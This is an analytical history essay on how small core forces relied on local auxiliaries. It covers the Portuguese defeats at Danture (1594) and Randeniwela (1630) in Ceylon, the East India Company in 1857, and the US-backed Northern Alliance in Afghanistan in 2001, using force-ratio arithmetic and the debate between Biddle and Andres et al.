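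These recruits were essential at Delhi, which the British retook in September before large reinforcements had arrived from home. Histories of the siege usually put the Company's effective strength at just under 9,000, of whom about 3,300 were British, and add some 2,000 men sent by the ruler of Kashmir. The British made up roughly 30 percent of the besiegers. Estimates of the number of rebels inside vary widely. If there were 30,000, they outnumbered the British by nine to one and the whole besieging force by less than three to one.

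The proportions were different at Lucknow in March 1858. Britain had by then shipped out tens of thousands of soldiers, and most of Sir Colin Campbell's infantry regiments were British. The ruler of Nepal added about 9,000 Gurkhas. Indian and Nepalese troops had helped the Company survive the first months, but the Company needed an army from Europe to finish the war. Cortés had no such army to call on when his allies went home in July 1521.

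The rebels had learned the same drill as the soldiers they faced, and they held plenty of artillery. But none of them had led a regiment before the mutiny, because the Company had never let an Indian rise above the junior ranks. The elderly Mughal emperor, whom they made their figurehead, had no revenue to pay them. Many British troops also carried the new rifle, which outranged the rebels' muskets.

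Seeley's claim about national feeling is only partly right. Hindu and Muslim soldiers rebelled together, and much of the countryside in Awadh joined them, which showed more than village patriotism. But the revolt did not spread to most of the south or the Punjab, and the British could still hire men from one region to fight those of another. After the war they relied less on Indian soldiers, keeping most of the artillery in European hands and raising the European share of the army from about a sixth to about a third.

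## Ceylon, 1594 and 1630: what happened when the Portuguese lost their auxiliaries

In 1594 and 1630, Portuguese armies in Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, lost nearly all their local troops deep inside the kingdom of Kandy and could not replace them. Both times the Portuguese soldiers stayed, with the same weapons and the same general, so the campaigns come close to an experiment on what a core force can do alone. By contrast, most of Cortés's allies went home in July 1521 but later returned, and the East India Company replaced many of its mutineers in 1857 with recruits from the Punjab.

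The Portuguese had gained a fort at Colombo by defending the king of Kotte, on the west coast, against his brother. The next king, Dharmapala, became a Christian and left his kingdom to the Portuguese crown. The Portuguese needed Sinhalese help even to hold the port. When enemy garrisons hemmed in Colombo after 1565, chiefs loyal to Dharmapala kept its defenders fed, as Pieris (1920) relates in *Ceylon and the Portuguese*.

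The Portuguese called their Sinhalese soldiers *lascarins*. According to *The Military Economy of Seventeenth Century Sri Lanka* (Pirani 2016), anyone who wanted to rule territory on the island had to compete in a market for soldiers, and native kings had as much trouble keeping their men as the Portuguese did. Many lascarins followed local commanders with ambitions of their own, whereas the Company's sepoys were commanded by European officers. A local commander who changed sides could take thousands of men with him.

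### Danture, 1594

By 1594 Kandy, on a plateau behind forested mountains, was the last independent kingdom on the island. Pedro Lopes de Sousa invaded it in July with about 1,000 Portuguese (estimates run from 800 to 1,474), 15,400 lascarins and an unknown number of South Indian mercenaries and porters. No muster roll of the Kandyan army survives, but revenue registers suggest about 10,000 men. The Kandyans therefore outnumbered the Portuguese alone by about ten to one, but with the lascarins included there were only about 0.6 defenders per attacker.

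Sousa also brought Dona Catarina, a girl of ten or twelve and the last heir of Kandy's former dynasty, whom he meant to crown as a Portuguese vassal. The reigning king, Vimaladharmasuriya, had once commanded lascarins for the Portuguese. He withdrew after one hard fight at the Balana pass and left his capital empty, and some Kandyan chiefs welcomed Dona Catarina.

The Portuguese soon lost this support. Their soldiers robbed and killed villagers, Sousa kept the new queen away from her subjects, and people heard that she would marry a Portuguese. Kandyans blocked the supply caravans and ambushed foragers. The army had brought food for a month, and it also had to feed the thousands of lascarins who gave it the advantage in numbers. Sousa sent 3,000 men to raid the province of Uva, where the inhabitants destroyed them on the fourth day of the raid.

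Most of the lascarins served under Jayavira Bandara, a mercenary leader who had recently deserted the neighbouring kingdom of Sitawaka for the Portuguese. He had asked Sousa to let Dona Catarina marry into his family, and Sousa had put him off. Vimaladharmasuriya had someone forge a letter in which Jayavira offered to help attack the Portuguese camp, and ordered the messenger carrying it to get caught. Sousa believed the letter, and his captains stabbed Jayavira to death.

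By the next morning most of the lascarins had fled, many of them to the king, and fewer than 1,000 remained. Sousa paid those men at once and again on 4 October, after which all but 300 deserted. Prompt pay evidently could not keep men in an army they expected to be defeated.

The Portuguese left the city on 5 October and ran out of food two days later. A party of 150 Portuguese and the 300 lascarins seized rice from a village but stayed to plunder it. Some 7,000 Kandyans felled trees across their way back and killed nearly all of them. On 8 October the last 368 Portuguese set out for Balana with a few lascarins. Vimaladharmasuriya waited until they had left the open ground, then surrounded them on the narrow Danture tract with 10,000 to 20,000 men. The Portuguese charged repeatedly and got about halfway. The 93 survivors surrendered the next morning.

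### The double effect of a defection

Sousa's coalition started with 6,400 more fighters than Kandy, leaving out the mercenaries. It would have lost this lead if 6,400 lascarins had gone home, or if only 3,200, about a fifth of all the lascarins, had joined the king, because each defector would have shrunk one army and enlarged the other.

The effect on the force ratio is less regular. Suppose *x* men leave an army of *A* men that faces an army of *B* men. The ratio rises from *B*/*A* to *B*/(*A* − *x*) if they go home, and to (*B* + *x*)/(*A* − *x*) if they join the enemy. Joining the enemy therefore multiplies the ratio by a further 1 + *x*/*B*, which is large only if the defectors are numerous compared with the army they join.

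Nobody recorded how many lascarins joined the Kandyan army at Danture. If Kandy still had 10,000 men of its own and ended with 20,000, the other 10,000 could have been lascarins, who would have doubled the final ratio from 27 to 54 opponents for each remaining Portuguese. But Kandyans from other parts of the kingdom had also joined by then, so the lascarins may have been only part of the increase. Even 27 to 1 is about 45 times the ratio in July.

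### Randeniwela, 1630

The captain-general Constantino de Sá de Noronha knew he was short of men. The prince of Uva had been raiding Portuguese territory, and Sá's lascarin commanders urged him to retaliate, while his Portuguese captains advised against it. He asked the government at Goa for reinforcements and received an order to stop trading in cinnamon and get on with the war. According to an article from the newspaper *The Island*, reproduced on AmazingLanka, the commanders who urged retaliation were already conspiring with Kandy.

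Sá marched in August. The Jesuit chronicler Fernão de Queiroz gives him 500 Portuguese and 13,000 lascarins against 40,000 Kandyans. The prince abandoned Badulla, his capital, and Sá's men burned the city, a temple and the rice in the fields. During the night the Kandyans occupied the surrounding hills and blocked the road back. One of the conspirators revealed the plot to Sá, who decided to break out towards the coast the next day.

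The lascarins formed both the vanguard and the rearguard. As the column was fording a river, a lascarin commander beheaded a Portuguese soldier and raised the head on a spear. At this signal, the Kandyans charged from the flank while the lascarins attacked from the front and behind.

Queiroz's figures give three Kandyans for each of Sá's men, lascarins included, before the signal. If all 13,000 lascarins had gone home, the ratio would have risen to 80 to one. Because they changed sides, it rose to 106 to one. Other accounts give Sá 1,500 Portuguese and 20,000 lascarins against some 35,000 Kandyans, which would mean a rise from 1.6 to one to 37 to one.

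Queiroz's 40,000 is probably too high. He also claimed 5,000 Kandyan dead on the last day at Danture, which modern estimates put at 5 percent of the kingdom's population. That implies about 100,000 people, of whom perhaps 25,000 were men of fighting age. The population may have grown by 1630, but hardly enough to field 40,000 warriors. The exact number matters little to the result, though, since the 13,000 defectors alone outnumbered the Portuguese 26 to one.

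Even so, the Portuguese drove off the first attack with their guns and fought their way down to the plain in a two-day retreat. A thunderstorm then soaked their powder, and Sá could not rescue his rearguard, which the Kandyans had trapped on the far side of a flooded river. On 25 August the remaining Portuguese, at most 400, fought from six in the morning until two in the afternoon, mainly with swords. Sá was killed, and about fifty men surrendered.

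### The evidence for treachery

Almost all the detailed evidence for 1630 is Portuguese. According to the AmazingLanka article, the most reliable of four accounts is an anonymous one from 1635 by someone who took part in the expedition. Another came from Sá's son, who wanted to clear his father's name and so had reason to blame the defeat on betrayal by Sá's officers rather than on Sá for leading 500 men into a trap. Queiroz wrote about half a century after the battle and, as Senewiratne notes in *The Conquista*, never visited Ceylon. He wanted the crown to reconquer the island and convert its people properly, so he presented the rebellion as apostasy by men who had never really become Christians.

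The Sinhalese authors had different reasons to be unreliable. Their war poems praise the Kandyan prince Rajasinha, who led the victorious army and later became king, and a successful plot added to his glory. The chronicle *Rajavaliya* gives Randeniwela only a few lines, but it confirms the forged letter of 1594, as does the Portuguese captain João Ribeiro. Their agreement has some value because the story makes Sousa look foolish, but both authors may have repeated a popular local tale.

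The sources also disagree about which side turned on the other first. In the short account of 1594 on the website Lakdiva, the Portuguese killed the lascarin commander on suspicion of treason, and his men then deserted. Pirani says instead that the future Vimaladharmasuriya mutinied during Sousa's march, which seems to merge this campaign with a revolt two years earlier. For 1630, Pirani reports the historian George Winius's view that Sá lost his soldiers' loyalty partly because he burned a place of worship that many of them used. That view is compatible with a plot among the commanders, because they still needed their men to follow them.

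These disagreements affect who was to blame more than how many troops each side had. In the Portuguese accounts, the lascarins left before the final defeat in both years, whether they had planned to leave, fled in fear or were offended.

### Whether Kandy would have won anyway

Soldiers are most likely to desert when their side is already losing, so these campaigns are not a true experiment. In 1594 the Portuguese were in serious trouble before Jayavira's murder. If 368 remained on 8 October and 150 had gone on the rice raid the day before, about 520 had left the city on the retreat. Nearly half the original 1,000 were therefore already gone when it began, although a few of these had returned to the coast with one of the captains. The mass desertion had happened only days before the retreat, so hunger, ambushes and earlier departures probably account for most of the loss.

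The terrain could also have destroyed a larger army. Invaders had to march in single file on forest paths, where the Kandyans felled trees in front of them and behind. The Spanish relief columns in Peru had been destroyed in a similar way in the gorges. Sousa's full coalition had forced the Balana pass in July, losing 17 Portuguese and many lascarins, while in October the Portuguese could not even reach it. This contrast does not show that the full coalition could have fought its way out, because the king had given up strong positions in July, perhaps to draw the invaders in.

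Supply and ambushes were also partly related to recruitment, in which the defender had the advantage in both campaigns. In 1594 the caravans stopped because Kandyans who had at first accepted Dona Catarina turned against the Portuguese. In 1630 the lascarin commanders helped persuade Sá to march into the mountains, then waited to attack until he was surrounded.

Earlier in 1594 the Portuguese had conquered Sitawaka, with 750 of their own soldiers and 6,000 lascarins against about 6,000 warriors. Jayavira fought on their side and the lascarins stayed loyal. The coalition count was 0.9, similar to the count at the start of the invasion of Kandy. This supports the view that losing the lascarins was decisive in Kandy a few months later, but Sitawaka was an easier target because it lay in the lowlands, its strongest king had just died, and Jayavira's defection had already weakened it.

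In 1655, however, the Portuguese won a battle even though 500 of their lascarins deserted during the fighting, according to Balagan's *Timeline for Colonial Ceylon*. Balagan's *Order of Battle for Colonial Ceylon*, a hobbyist's summary of a modern history, gives the Portuguese captain Gaspar Figueira about 260 Portuguese, 37 soldiers of mixed descent and either 1,700 or 4,000 lascarins. King Rajasinha had between 19,000 and 40,000 men.

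| Stage | Portuguese | Auxiliaries | Opponents | Core-force count | Coalition count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sitawaka, 1594 | 750 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 8 | 0.9 |
| Kandy, July 1594 | 1,000 | 15,400 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.6 |
| After Jayavira's murder | about 520 | under 1,000 | 10,000–20,000 | 19–38 | 7–13 |
| After the second desertion | about 520 | 300 | 10,000–20,000 | 19–38 | 12–24 |
| Danture, 8 October | 368 | a few | 10,000–20,000 | 27–54 | about 27–54 |
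| Badulla, 1630, before the defection | 500 | 13,000 | 40,000 | 80 | 3 |
| Badulla, 1630, after the defection | 500 | none | 53,000 | 106 | 106 |
| Figueira, 1655, before the desertion | about 260 | 1,700–4,000 | 19,000–40,000 | 73–154 | 4–20 |

If Figueira's auxiliaries were as good as the king's soldiers, then under the linear law each Portuguese must have been worth 58 to 147 men. That is hard to believe, so either the figures for the king's army are too high or much of it never fought. Still, Figueira won in the lowlands with at least 1,200 lascarins beside him, whereas Sousa and Sá had almost none left and were trying to escape from the mountains. So a coalition could apparently survive losing some of its lascarins.

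Queiroz's casualty figures, if accurate, would also give the Portuguese a large battlefield edge. His figure of 5,000 Kandyan dead at Danture is 18 times the 275 Portuguese who fell on the last day. But the Kandyans mostly shot from cover and avoided close combat, so they are unlikely to have lost 5,000 men, a quarter to a half of their army. For the last battle in 1630, he gives 4,000 Kandyan dead and says the fight lasted as long as it did because the attackers had orders to take the Portuguese, or at least Sá, alive. If that is true, they were not fighting as they normally would. The repulse of the first attack at Badulla, when the Portuguese still had dry powder, is better evidence that they contributed more to the coalition than their small numbers.

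In Kandy, then, the Portuguese needed their auxiliaries, at least to get out alive. But local soldiers might not have been enough without the Portuguese. After Danture, Kandy could not follow up its victory because the Portuguese still held their lowland strongholds. After Randeniwela, the Kandyans took 26 days to reach Colombo. They had the larger army and many of Sá's former lascarins, but they failed to take the port. Walls and access to the sea had saved it in 1587, when, according to Wikipedia's *Sinhalese–Portuguese War*, 300 Portuguese soldiers and 700 lascarins defended it against 50,000 besiegers, a ratio of 50 to one even with the lascarins counted. Rajasinha allied himself with the Dutch to drive the Portuguese from their coastal forts, but by 1658 the Dutch had taken the forts for themselves.

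## Afghanistan, 2001: American special forces and the Northern Alliance

In 2001 the United States put a few hundred of its own people on the ground in Afghanistan, about as many as the Portuguese who could not fight their way out of the mountains of Ceylon after their lascarins left. But the Americans could call in aircraft that the Taliban had almost no means of shooting down, and the Taliban government fell within two months. Military analysts still disagree about how much of the victory was due to the aircraft and how much to the Afghans fighting on the ground.

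That government was the Taliban, an Islamist movement that sheltered al-Qaeda, which carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its main opponent in a long civil war was the Northern Alliance, a loose group of commanders with their own followers. Stephen Biddle's *Afghanistan and the Future of Warfare* (2002) reconstructed the campaign from interviews with 46 American participants. The bombing began on 7 October, and small special forces teams soon joined the main Alliance commanders to direct it. Mazar-e-Sharif, in the north, fell on 10 November and Kabul, the capital, three days later. The Taliban leaders fled Kandahar, their southern stronghold, on 6 December.

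### Counting a force that fights from the air

The American ground force is usually put at 316 special forces soldiers and about 110 CIA officers, and the Northern Alliance at about 15,000 fighters. *Winning With Allies* (Andres, Wills and Griffith, 2005) credits the victory to only about 50 special forces personnel, presumably the teams at the front. Biddle puts the Taliban at 40,000 to 50,000, of whom 8,000 to 12,000 were foreigners, many from al-Qaeda. He estimates that the two Afghan armies together had 60,000 to 80,000 troops, which leaves 10,000 to 40,000 for the Alliance, so 15,000 may be too low.

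| Case | Americans | Afghan allies | Opponents | Core-force count | Coalition count | Outcome count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual figures | 426 | 15,000 | 40,000–50,000 | 94–117 | 2.6–3.2 | 129–153 |
| Front-line teams only | 50 | 15,000 | 40,000–50,000 | 800–1,000 | 2.7–3.3 | 1,100–1,300 |
| Larger Alliance | 426 | 30,000 | 40,000–50,000 | 94–117 | 1.3–1.6 | 164–188 |
| Foreign fighters only | 426 | 15,000 | 8,000–12,000 | 19–28 | 0.5–0.8 | 54–63 |

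The last row approximates the later battles. Most of the Afghan Taliban gave up after their first defeats, and Biddle accepts that this made the two sides more even in the fighting of November and December. The outcome count fits this case badly because the allies did not end up under American rule. The Alliance's commanders took over ministries and provinces, and Andres and colleagues stress that Afghans largely governed the country in 2002.

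A different problem with the core-force count is that most of the Americans who did the killing were not in Afghanistan. Navy fighters flew more than 700 miles each way from their carriers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *An Air War Like No Other*. If the Taliban had 45,000 men and the Alliance 15,000, then under the linear law each of the 426 Americans must have been worth 70 ordinary fighters. Using Andres and colleagues' count of 50 Americans raises that figure to 600. An aircraft carrier has a crew of about 5,000, and adding two such crews to either count lowers the figure to about three. None of these figures measures skill in combat. A man with a radio and a laser designator can direct one bomber or twenty, so the number of Americans on the ground is a poor measure of the firepower they brought.

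The square-law equations can be adapted to this situation. Suppose that bombing kills at the same rate as φ extra soldiers would, and that the enemy cannot shoot the aircraft down. With T allies and B defenders of equal quality, each killing at rate a,

dB/dt = −a(T + φ) and dT/dt = −aB.

The quantity (T + φ)² − B² then stays constant, and both armies run out of men at the same moment if

B² = T² + 2φT.

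With 15,000 allies against 45,000 defenders, the bombing has to kill defenders as fast as 60,000 soldiers would. With 30,000 allies, that figure falls to 18,750. Doubling the allies cuts the bombing required by more than two thirds because a larger ground force lasts longer, which gives the aircraft more time to bomb. But bombs kill far fewer people who are well hidden, so φ also depends on how well the defenders hide. Much of Biddle's argument is about how well the Taliban and al-Qaeda hid.

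### What the bombs left alive

In 2002 many commentators thought the bombing had won the war almost by itself, and the Afghans only had to guard the American teams and occupy the ground afterwards. Biddle replied that this method could work almost anywhere only if the Americans could find the enemy from a distance, kill what they found, and leave their allies little to do.

In the first weeks, the Afghan Taliban were usually easy to spot. They stood on ridge crests and left their vehicles in the open, and at Bishqab on 21 October the Americans saw them from eight to ten kilometres away. At Tarin Kowt on 18 November, a Taliban column drove up an exposed road towards a village whose frightened defenders were ready to leave. Air strikes destroyed much of the column, and the survivors fled. Biddle concedes that allies did not need to be skilled for fights like these.

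The foreign fighters, who did more and more of the fighting from late October, were harder to kill. At Bai Beche, a hamlet south of Mazar-e-Sharif, al-Qaeda held old Soviet-built trenches with overhead cover. American aircraft bombed the whole position for more than two days, but enough defenders survived to drive back a cavalry charge by the Alliance general Abdul Rashid Dostum. The Americans called in more strikes and told Dostum's men to prepare for another attack, which the horsemen mistook for an order to charge. Several laser-guided bombs were already falling, and the American commander thought he was about to kill his allies, but the bombs landed seconds before the horsemen arrived. The horsemen galloped through the dust and came out behind the defenders, who abandoned the trenches to avoid being surrounded. The Taliban had committed all their available reserves there, and Mazar-e-Sharif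 fell five days later.

At Bai Beche, two days of bombing did not clear the trench system, and ground troops had to attack it. The battle is weaker evidence that those troops had to be skilled. Their charge succeeded because it followed the bombs more closely than anyone would have dared to plan, and Biddle himself says luck played an important part.

A better test of skill came in early December on Highway 4, south of Kandahar. The forces of the southern commander Gul Agha Shirzai included two factions that differed greatly in skill. One moved in short bounds, used the ground for cover and timed its advances to follow the air strikes. The American officer with the other called it "an armed mob". On 5 December the less skilled faction repeatedly attacked a dug-in al-Qaeda position near the Arghestan Bridge and failed each time. The more skilled faction took over the next day and captured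 it. Both fought the same enemy and had American air support, so the difference in skill is the obvious explanation, although the defenders had been through another day of fighting by then.

Al-Qaeda survivors, probably including Osama bin Laden, had retreated to caves at Tora Bora, in the White Mountains near Pakistan. The Americans bombed heavily, but their Afghan allies were reluctant to close with the defenders, many of whom had escaped across the border by the time the 16-day battle ended on 17 December. Biddle counts this as a failure to commit trained and motivated ground troops. Yet the Afghans had joined a war against the Taliban, and once the Taliban had fallen they had much less reason to die hunting bin Laden. Better training would not necessarily have made them more willing to attack.

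During Operation Anaconda, in eastern Afghanistan's Shah-i-Kot valley in March 2002, American commanders searched a battlefield of about ten by ten kilometres with every available surveillance system, but found fewer than half of the al-Qaeda positions before the troops made contact. On one hill, which aircraft had bombed for more than a week, American infantry found men still fighting from a command post with five craters from 2,000-pound satellite-guided bombs around it.

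General Mohammed Zia's Afghans were supposed to drive al-Qaeda out of three villages. Biddle writes that fire from the surrounding slopes pinned them down and that they withdrew when they could not advance. Laborie describes them as poorly motivated men who left at the first sign of trouble. According to other histories of the operation, an American gunship had also fired on Zia's column by mistake, and most of the bombing his men expected before the attack never came. If so, their retreat is poor evidence about what weak allies can do with good air support. American infantry did much of the remaining fighting.

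Biddle concluded that air power decided battles between ground forces of roughly equal skill, but could not save allies who were much less skilled than their enemies. In *Allies, Airpower, and Modern Warfare*, Biddle (2005) extended the comparison to Iraq and still held that the allies' skills and motivation must match the enemy's.

Biddle also argued that defections did not decide the campaign. About 3,000 Taliban surrendered around Mazar-e-Sharif and up to 5,000 at Konduz, and many others changed sides, but nearly all did so after Bai Beche. American officers in the north had seen few defections before then. If that is right, much of the advantage in recruitment came from success in battle, as it had when Tlaxcala offered Cortés an alliance. But all 46 of his interviewees were on the American side, and they may not have known what Afghan commanders were saying to one another. Many of those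 commanders had fought the Soviets together, and the CIA was handing out large sums of cash.

The Americans had no time to make their allies into better soldiers, as the East India Company had done with pay and drill. Dostum received his first significant delivery of weapons at two in the morning on the day of Bai Beche, and it contained only small arms, ammunition and rocket-propelled grenades. He and the other commanders had already been fighting the Taliban for years before the Americans came.

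### The case for weaker allies

Andres and colleagues replied in the same issue of *International Security*. They thought that planners had been much too quick to dismiss using the Afghan method elsewhere, and that precision bombing could make even a weaker ally strong enough to win. They noted that about 50 special forces personnel did a job that planners had expected to require 50,000 American troops. That comparison shows how many fewer American troops were needed, but it is not a force ratio because it leaves out the Afghans who took the place of most of those troops.

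Wills (2006), in *Airpower, Afghanistan, and the Future of Warfare*, argues that aircraft cannot win alone because ground troops are needed to force the enemy to concentrate, which exposes him to heavy losses from precision bombing. If he spreads out to survive, he has fewer men at any one place to stop an advance. On this view, the allies need only be good enough to pose a threat, a much lower standard than matching the enemy man for man.

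This is a reasonable answer to the finding that some defenders always survive bombing. Al-Qaeda's hidden positions at Anaconda were hard to destroy, but men in scattered holes on a mountainside cannot hold a country. The answer is less convincing for a single strong position that the allies have to take, such as the one at the Arghestan Bridge, where a few survivors with automatic weapons stopped men who did not know how to advance under fire.

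Both sides had institutional interests in the answer. Biddle worked for the US Army War College and concluded that the army would need more infantry. Wills was an air force pilot whose thesis advisers were Andres and Griffith, and he concluded that the armed forces should give more weight to air power. Wills acknowledged that the question affected the services' budgets. These interests are a reason to prefer evidence from individual battles to either side's description of the whole war, though they don't make either argument wrong.

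### What would settle it

For most battles, the two views agree that bombing will destroy an exposed enemy and that skilled allies with air support will usually beat a dug-in one. They differ on what happens when low-skilled troops with plenty of air support attack determined defenders under good cover. Biddle expects such attacks to fail or nearly fail. If Andres and colleagues are right, the attacks should usually succeed, though perhaps after more bombing and with more allied deaths.

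A fair test would need a judgement of the allies' skill from before the battle, because anyone who infers skill from the result will find that skilled allies always win. Biddle has such a judgement for Highway 4, where the American officers described how each faction moved. For the campaign as a whole, he infers that the two armies were about equal in quality because the Taliban had failed to dislodge the Alliance from roughly 15 percent of the country during the civil war. Sinno (2015) describes an Alliance in much worse condition. In his account, the Taliban held more than nine tenths of the country by September 2001 and were preparing to finish off the Alliance after al-Qaeda had assassinated its best commander, Ahmad Shah Massoud. If the Alliance was close to defeat, the bombing rescued a weaker ally, as Andres and colleagues believe. But the Alliance was also much smaller than the Taliban,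 so it could have been losing even if its soldiers were just as good.

It would also help to know how many defenders were still shooting when the ground troops arrived, and whether they had started to leave before the attack or only when they saw it coming. At Bai Beche they left after the horsemen had got behind them, which supports Biddle's argument. At Polanyi Canyon, two days later, the advancing Afghans found only destroyed or abandoned positions, as one would expect if bombing alone could clear the way. But the defenders there had been visible from more than four kilometres away, so Biddle would have predicted the same result.

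### Northern Iraq, 2003

The American invasion of Iraq came closer to testing a prediction made in advance. Biddle wrote in 2002 that the Kurds, the most likely allies in the north, had repeatedly proved even less skilled than the Iraqi army, and that they could not replace American or British ground forces without long retraining. When Turkey refused to let an American division cross its territory, Kurdish fighters and a few special forces battalions had to take on the Iraqi army in the north with air support. A brigade of American paratroopers arrived later but did little fighting.

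Iraq had stationed 13 divisions in the north, more than in the south. If, as a rough guess, they averaged 8,000 men and the Kurds had 60,000, the Iraqis outnumbered the coalition by a little under two to one. Kirkuk and Mosul still fell on 10 and 11 April, and few if any large Iraqi units reached Baghdad in fighting order to help defend it. A Middle East Institute case study presents the partnership between the CIA and the special forces in the north as a model for future wars. By Biddle's ranking, the weaker army won, so the campaign counts in favour of Andres and colleagues.

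It does not count for much, though. More than 100,000 American and British troops were advancing from the south, and Baghdad fell on 9 April, the day before Kirkuk. Iraqi soldiers in the north had little reason to die for a collapsing government. Biddle's condition covers motivation as well as skill, and the Kurds were clearly more motivated. Separating the two views would require evidence from Iraqi units that stayed in good positions and fought before Baghdad fell.

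The fight at the Debecka crossroads on 6 April, one of the hardest in the north, doesn't fit either view neatly. About 30 Americans had expected 200 Kurds to join them, but only about 80 came. When Iraqi armoured vehicles counter-attacked, the Americans stopped them mainly with their own shoulder-fired guided missiles. An American aircraft then bombed the wrong place and killed more than a dozen Kurds. The core force's large battlefield advantage that day had little to do with the allies' skill or air power.

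### The collapse of 2021

Andres and colleagues also claimed that fighting through local allies makes the transition to stability and democracy easier, because the allies end the war in control of their own country. This was a reasonable inference in 2005. But by the end of 2014, when President Obama declared American combat operations over, American troops had spent many years fighting a Taliban insurgency. The United States then spent nearly six more years training, advising and equipping the Afghan forces, as Storch (2023) told Congress. In total, it spent nearly $90 billion on those forces since 2002, according to *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), a report by the American inspector general for Afghanistan reconstruction (SIGAR).

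In August 2021 the Taliban took almost the entire country in 11 days. VOA puts the government's forces at 300,000, and a common estimate for the Taliban is 75,000, so on paper the government had four men for every attacker. The government's real number was lower because commanders had invented soldiers to collect their pay, but a lack of men does not explain why so many units surrendered without serious resistance. Storch cites a finding that even the Taliban had not expected the government to collapse so fast.

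VOA reports that SIGAR attributes the collapse of the Afghan forces in 2021 to two American presidents' decisions to withdraw troops and contractors while those forces still could not sustain themselves. The contractors had kept the Afghan air force flying. In a podcast transcript published by the 106th Rescue Wing, the historian Conrad Crane argues that since the Second World War the United States has made the mistake of building allied armies in its own image, which need more firepower and supplies than they can provide for themselves. By 2021 the Afghan army had come to depend on American aircraft, which the Northern Alliance had fought without for years before the 2001 campaign.

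American aircraft still flew from bases outside the country to slow the Taliban and protect the main cities, according to War on the Rocks. These strikes were far fewer than in 2001, so their failure does not fairly test air power. However, both sides of the earlier dispute assumed an ally willing to fight, and in the bombing equation above, φ contributes nothing once T falls to zero.

The withdrawal also changed what Afghan soldiers expected. SIGAR found that their morale fell when the Americans left and that the February 2020 commitment to a rapid withdrawal had "sealed" their fate, according to Defense One's *U.S. Lacked ‘Political Will’, Resources To Build Up Afghan Forces, Report Finds* (2023). The Taliban took advantage of this. According to an opinion column in The Express Tribune, they offered government soldiers a peaceful surrender and a safe return home, without requiring them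 to join the Taliban or fight their former comrades.

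## What the cases show about where the decisive advantage lay

The table lists one engagement from each of the five wars, along with what happened when the conqueror had no auxiliaries or lost them. For Plassey, the lower figures include only the troops engaged, and the higher figures include all the troops present.

| Case | Core-force count | Coalition count | Outcome count | Without auxiliaries | What the core force supplied |
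|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, siege of 1521 | 80–89 | 0.27–3.2 | 116–379 | Held the camps and the lake for weeks, but made little progress | Horses, steel, armed ships, a partner that rival cities could accept |
| Peru, Cusco, 1536 | 510–1,020 | 144–287 | 513–1,023 | Had none at Cajamarca in 1532, yet captured Atahualpa | Horses, steel, experience from earlier conquests |
| India, Plassey, 1757 | 12–50 | 4–17 | 14–52 | Replaced the mutineers of 1857 with other Indians and troops from Britain | Drill, officers, regular pay |
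| Ceylon, Kandy, July 1594 | 10 | 0.6 | 25 | Lost the whole army within days | Firearms, swords, coastal forts, a claimant to the throne |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | 94–117 | 2.6–3.2 | 129–153 | Could not save the government in 2021, when its army stopped fighting | Aircraft, money, men to direct the bombing |

With allied troops counted, the armies were about even in too few of these cases to show that the conquerors' advantage lay in recruitment.

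The number of opponents per core soldier (the core-force count) equals the number per coalition member (the coalition count) multiplied by the coalition's size relative to its core. On Cortés's figures for the siege, his coalition was 84.3 times as large as his Spanish force and faced 1.054 defenders per man, which gives a core-force count of 89. The allies therefore closed almost the whole gap in numbers. In Afghanistan, allies closed most of it, reducing the ratio from 94 to 2.6. At Plassey, the sepoys only tripled Clive's force. The plot that kept three quarters of the Nawab's army idle mattered more, since it cut the number of opponents by a factor of four. At Cusco, the allies multiplied the Spanish force by less than four. Even if the besieging army was only a tenth of the lowest estimate, each defender would still have faced 14 attackers, and recruiting allies does not explain how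 the garrison survived.

Kandy poses another problem for the inference, because a troop count doesn't show whether a commander will keep his troops. Sousa had more fighters than the king in July, but he failed to keep them and lost everything.

The inference is also incomplete where the totals really were equal, because equal numbers at the last battle do not show why the allies had come. They may have come partly because of the conqueror's performance in earlier battles.

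### Joining the likely winner

The economic historian Philip Hoffman (2015) makes this argument in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* against historians who attribute Cortés's victory to other peoples' hatred of the Aztecs. He agrees that the allies were crucial, but argues that they chose to join because they could not defeat the Aztecs alone and could with Cortés, whose weapons opened breaches in the Aztec lines for them to exploit. He considers Spanish technology and Indigenous numbers "complementary", and treats the allies' decision as evidence of the technology's power. He applies the same reasoning to the Asian allies of the Portuguese at Malacca, a port the Portuguese captured against odds of nearly twenty to one.

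He traces the technology to what economists call a tournament, a contest in which the hope of a prize drives every competitor to enormous effort. European rulers fought one another for centuries over territory, money and glory, spent heavily on gunpowder weapons and learned from their mistakes. Rulers elsewhere also fought often, but in his view political and military conditions gave them less reason or ability to keep improving the same weapons.

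The order of events often supports Hoffman. Tlaxcala offered Cortés an alliance after fighting him, most of the Taliban who changed sides did so after their defeat at Bai Beche, and the plotters in Bengal dealt with the Company after it had frightened the Nawab into a treaty. Cempoala is a partial exception because it joined Cortés before he had beaten any major highland power, though it may have heard of his earlier fighting on the coast.

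A small battlefield edge can have a large effect on recruitment if each potential ally waits until the conqueror's chance of winning is high enough. In a hypothetical example, four cities want to overthrow an empire. The boldest will join a war that has at least a 20 percent chance of success, and the others require 35, 50 and 65 percent. The conqueror's own force has a 20 percent chance, and each city that joins adds 15 points. The boldest city joins, which raises the chance to 35 percent and brings in the next, and so on until all four have joined and the chance is 80 percent. With slightly worse weapons, the conqueror might have started at 15 percent, and no city would have joined.

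But nobody would have joined an equally good core force either if the boldest city had hated the empire a little less and so required 25 percent before joining. A core force that started at 15 percent could still have won that city over with a marriage or a promise of lower tribute. The others would then have followed, given the same 15-point increases and a small concession to each. Weapons, grievances and diplomacy can each decide the outcome in such a case, so calling one of them the real cause is arbitrary. The process can also run in reverse, as it did when most of Cortés's allies went home after the defeat of 30 June 1521.

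Hoffman's claim is harder to test because he defines technology so broadly. He includes weapons, ships and fortresses, but also tactics, training, supply and administration, which he compares to computer software. This is reasonable because a musket is of little use to men who cannot load it under fire. But the Company's ability to pay its sepoys on time then arguably counts as technology too, which makes much of its recruitment advantage technological by definition.

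Hoffman's argument is also better at explaining why allies join than why they stay. Sousa's men had the same weapons in October 1594 as in July, when more than 15,000 lascarins marched with them. Hoffman could answer that the Portuguese no longer looked like winners in October, but that was partly because they had robbed the villagers who might have fed them and murdered the commander of most of their troops.

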